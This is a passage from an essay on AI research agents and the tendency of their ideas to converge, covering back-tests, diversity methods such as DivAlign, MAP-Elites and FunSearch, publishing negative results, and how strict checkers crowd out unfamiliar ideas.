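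These figures measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't show whether it could discover anything. The models may also know too little for a fair test. In *Chronologic* (2026), which measures how well models represent the past, Talkie-1930 scored about 20 out of 100 on knowledge questions, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. If Talkie-1930 failed to discover something that physicists found in the 1930s, that might be because it had never properly learned the physics of the 1920s.

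A good back-test would have to avoid hints. Asking a model trained only on text up to 1904 whether two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another would give away much of special relativity. The test should also include cases in which the established approach turned out to be right, because otherwise an agent that rejected every consensus would get a high score.

Tang and Yang's comparison with the next year's keywords is the closest thing to a back-test that has results. Even GPT-5.4 did worse than people, although its training data almost certainly included papers from that year. However, keywords measure how popular a topic is rather than whether work on it led to discoveries.

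An unpublished discovery can serve the same purpose without an old model. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues mention a celebrated case in which an AI system reached a finding that a laboratory had made but not yet published. One success can't show how often agents miss such findings, so researchers would need to collect many unpublished results in advance and report every attempt.

### What keeps agents apart?

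Giving agents different starting points is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. It seemed to help in Anthropic's April experiment, but in the August one the extra variety disappeared after about 20 methods and the final scores were no better. Agents probably need a continuing reason to keep trying different approaches.

Using models from several companies helps a little. In Tang and Yang's study, it closed about a third of the gap in breadth between AI ideas and human papers. A more capable model won't necessarily help. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the research directions Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested were slightly more repetitive than those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

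Their paper from July tests a remedy called DivAlign, which coordinates suggestions across a whole community. They built profiles of 95 AI researchers from their publications and had Haiku propose five research directions for each person. The model then scored how well each direction fitted that person, based on whether they could carry it out, understand the relevant literature and learn something new. Finally, a program chose one direction per person by maximising

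fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already chosen.

Suppose one direction has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to something the program has already given a colleague, so its total is 0.62. Another has a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.4, so its total is 0.68. The program picks the second, and the researcher gets a direction that fits only slightly less well.

| How the system chose directions | Similarity to the closest other direction | Fit |
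|---|---|---|
| One suggestion from a short profile | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| One suggestion from a detailed profile | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Best fit among five suggestions | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Five suggestions, with a penalty for similarity | 0.608 | 0.773 |

More detailed profiles didn't reduce the overlap between suggestions, but generating several options and coordinating the choice among them did, and the suggestions fit almost as well. In a blind comparison, sixteen AI researchers more often preferred DivAlign's sets of suggestions to those from short profiles for breadth, distinctness and quality.

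But the same model proposed the directions and scored their fit, and nobody carried them out. Si and colleagues found that ratings of an idea before the experiment were usually a poor guide to how it turned out. DivAlign also keeps researchers close to their own past work, so although it can stop two people from getting the same suggestion, it may not lead anyone to an approach outside the field's existing lines of research.

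Agents can give varied answers while all thinking the same way. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tested temporary dissent in groups of language models. The dissent helped GPT-4o mini, as research on human groups would predict, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the answers became more varied without the models really revising their views. A developer should therefore check whether dissent leads to different experiments or better forecasts, not just different wording.

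Some search algorithms preserve variety by design. An ordinary search keeps whichever candidates score best, so the candidates it keeps tend to become alike. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, sorts candidates into cells by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. A search for training methods might have separate cells for methods that change the data, the network and the learning rule. A new method for changing the data would compete only with other methods that change the data, and a weak but unusual idea could survive long enough for someone to improve it.

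FunSearch, which found new mathematical results by writing programs, does something similar with separate populations, or "islands". It periodically clears out the weakest islands and restarts them with programs from the successful ones. These methods suit problems where solutions can be scored quickly and reliably. Someone also has to choose the cells, and an idea that nobody has thought of won't have one. If physicists in 1890 had sorted theories of light by the properties of the aether, a theory without an aether would have had no cell.

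No comparable experiment has tested reserving resources for unpopular approaches, but the calculation with 100 researchers suggests that a small reserve could protect against the popular approach failing. There is also some historical support. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had strong arguments that no force could move continents, yet a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, continued to develop the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks science was better off for their persistence. However, such examples are easy to choose in hindsight, and many stubborn minorities turned out to be wrong.

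Agents are easier to redirect than people. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* points to the practical difficulty of moving scientists from one method to another, and to the importance of planning how to train and recruit them. A developer can redirect an agent by changing its instructions, but keeping it on the new course may be harder. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' projects dropped their ambitious ideas after small, disappointing tests and finished with most of their model budget unspent. A developer could reserve part of the budget for ideas the agent has abandoned.

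Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Denario project* that AI systems explore many possibilities superficially while people pursue the best ones in depth. That would save people a lot of time, but a superficial test may reject the ideas that need more work before they succeed.

Publishing failed experiments should help agents avoid repeating them, and it would correct some of the bias in the literature that Chauhan describes. None of the studies of crowding tests whether publishing failures would also make agents' ideas more varied. The ulcer story shows a risk, because the 1954 study was a published negative result. If a thousand agents read that an approach failed, they may all abandon it at once. A useful report of a failure would therefore include how much effort went into the attempt, the smallest effect it could have detected, and which versions nobody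 tried.

### Strict checks and unfamiliar ideas

Efforts to prevent stagnation can conflict with efforts to catch unsound work, because strict checks favour familiar questions that already have tests. In Ho and colleagues' study, models told to be strict rejected most of the sound proposals along with the flawed ones. If strict models reject sound proposals more often when they are unusual, strictness narrows the range of research.

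Suppose 90 of every 100 proposals are familiar, 10 are unfamiliar, and all are sound. A checker accepts 90% of the familiar proposals but only 45% of the unfamiliar ones, which are harder for it to confirm. Unfamiliar work then makes up 5.3% of what it accepts instead of 10%. If agents learn to propose the two kinds in the accepted proportions, the unfamiliar share falls to about 1.4% after three rounds. The checker has then almost eliminated unfamiliar approaches without ever accepting unsound work.

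Relaxing the checks for all unfamiliar ideas would let in more errors where people are least able to spot them. An alternative is to separate believing a theory from pursuing it, a distinction Kitcher discusses. Du Toit's colleagues could reasonably doubt continental drift and still be glad that someone was working on it. A research organisation could likewise let an agent spend a limited budget on an unproven idea, but forbid other agents to rely on the results until the idea passes a strict check.

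The organisation would have to enforce this carefully, because agents may search its files and treat a provisional finding as established. It would also have to pay for the checks. Checking an unfamiliar idea might require a new baseline, a new dataset or several weeks of an expert's time, and if nobody pays for these, the idea will stay provisional however good it is.
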